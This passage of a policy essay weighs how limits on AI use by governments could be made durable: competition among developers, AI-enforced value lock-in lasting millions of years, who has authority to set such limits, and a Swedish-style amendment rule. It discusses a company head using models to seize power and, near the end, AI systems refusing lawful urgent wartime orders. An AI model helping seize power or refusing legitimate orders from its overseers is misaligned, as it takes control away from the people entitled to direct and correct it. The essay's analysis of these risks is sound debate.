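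Having several independent AI developers would help against some rivals but not others. If the head of one company tried to use its models to seize power, the government and the public could use competing models to help detect and resist the attempt. This is a strong reason to avoid depending on one supplier, as Davidson and colleagues recommend.

The same competition also helps a government looking for a supplier without limits. If five capable developers each have an 80 per cent chance of refusing a dangerous request, independently of one another, the chance that all five refuse is about one in three. With ten developers, it is about one in nine. Competition restrains governments only if the developers accept a common minimum set of limits, and a voluntary minimum would tempt each of them to win contracts by going below it. A legal minimum avoids this, but the government it restrains must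 then pass it and leave it in place.

### Whose preferences would last

Making limits harder to remove would also protect bad ones. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do nearly everything people can, could preserve an institution's goals far longer than human successors can. Constitutions change partly because their authors die and later judges read the text differently. Digital systems can store exact copies of themselves and correct errors in the copies, so an AI with the founders' values could settle disputes centuries later about what the founders meant. If developers had learned to give AI the goals they intended, and a dominant power put such systems in charge, Finnveden and colleagues think those goals could last millions of years.

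Hirschl's objection to courts would then apply much more strongly. South Africa's later parliaments could amend its property clause, and later presidents could appoint judges. If AI systems enforced a limit and protected it from any change, future majorities could have no such way to correct it.

Even limits that can be removed raise the question of who should have the authority to set them. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case, argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It also argues that a supplier able to withhold critical technology or set conditions on access to it creates an operational risk, even if it intends no sabotage. How Claude responds to people around the world depends partly on which bids for power Anthropic's unelected leaders consider legitimate.

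The objection applies more strongly to Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare than to its limit on mass surveillance. Mass surveillance of Americans would threaten whichever party was out of office, so a ban on it resembles the neutral protection that rivals seek from a court. The limit on autonomous warfare rested on Anthropic's assessment of how reliable Claude was in early 2026. That assessment could become outdated within a year, and a later government would have good reason to want it reviewed.

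A country could make limits on AI durable without making them permanent by adopting a rule like Sweden's for amending its constitution. If two successive legislatures had to approve any weakening of the ban on AI surveillance, the opposition could campaign against the change in the election between them, but a lasting majority could still make it. However, a government that discovered in wartime that its AI systems were refusing lawful and urgent orders might have to wait years to correct them. The rule therefore best suits limits that a lawful government would seldom need to lift quickly.
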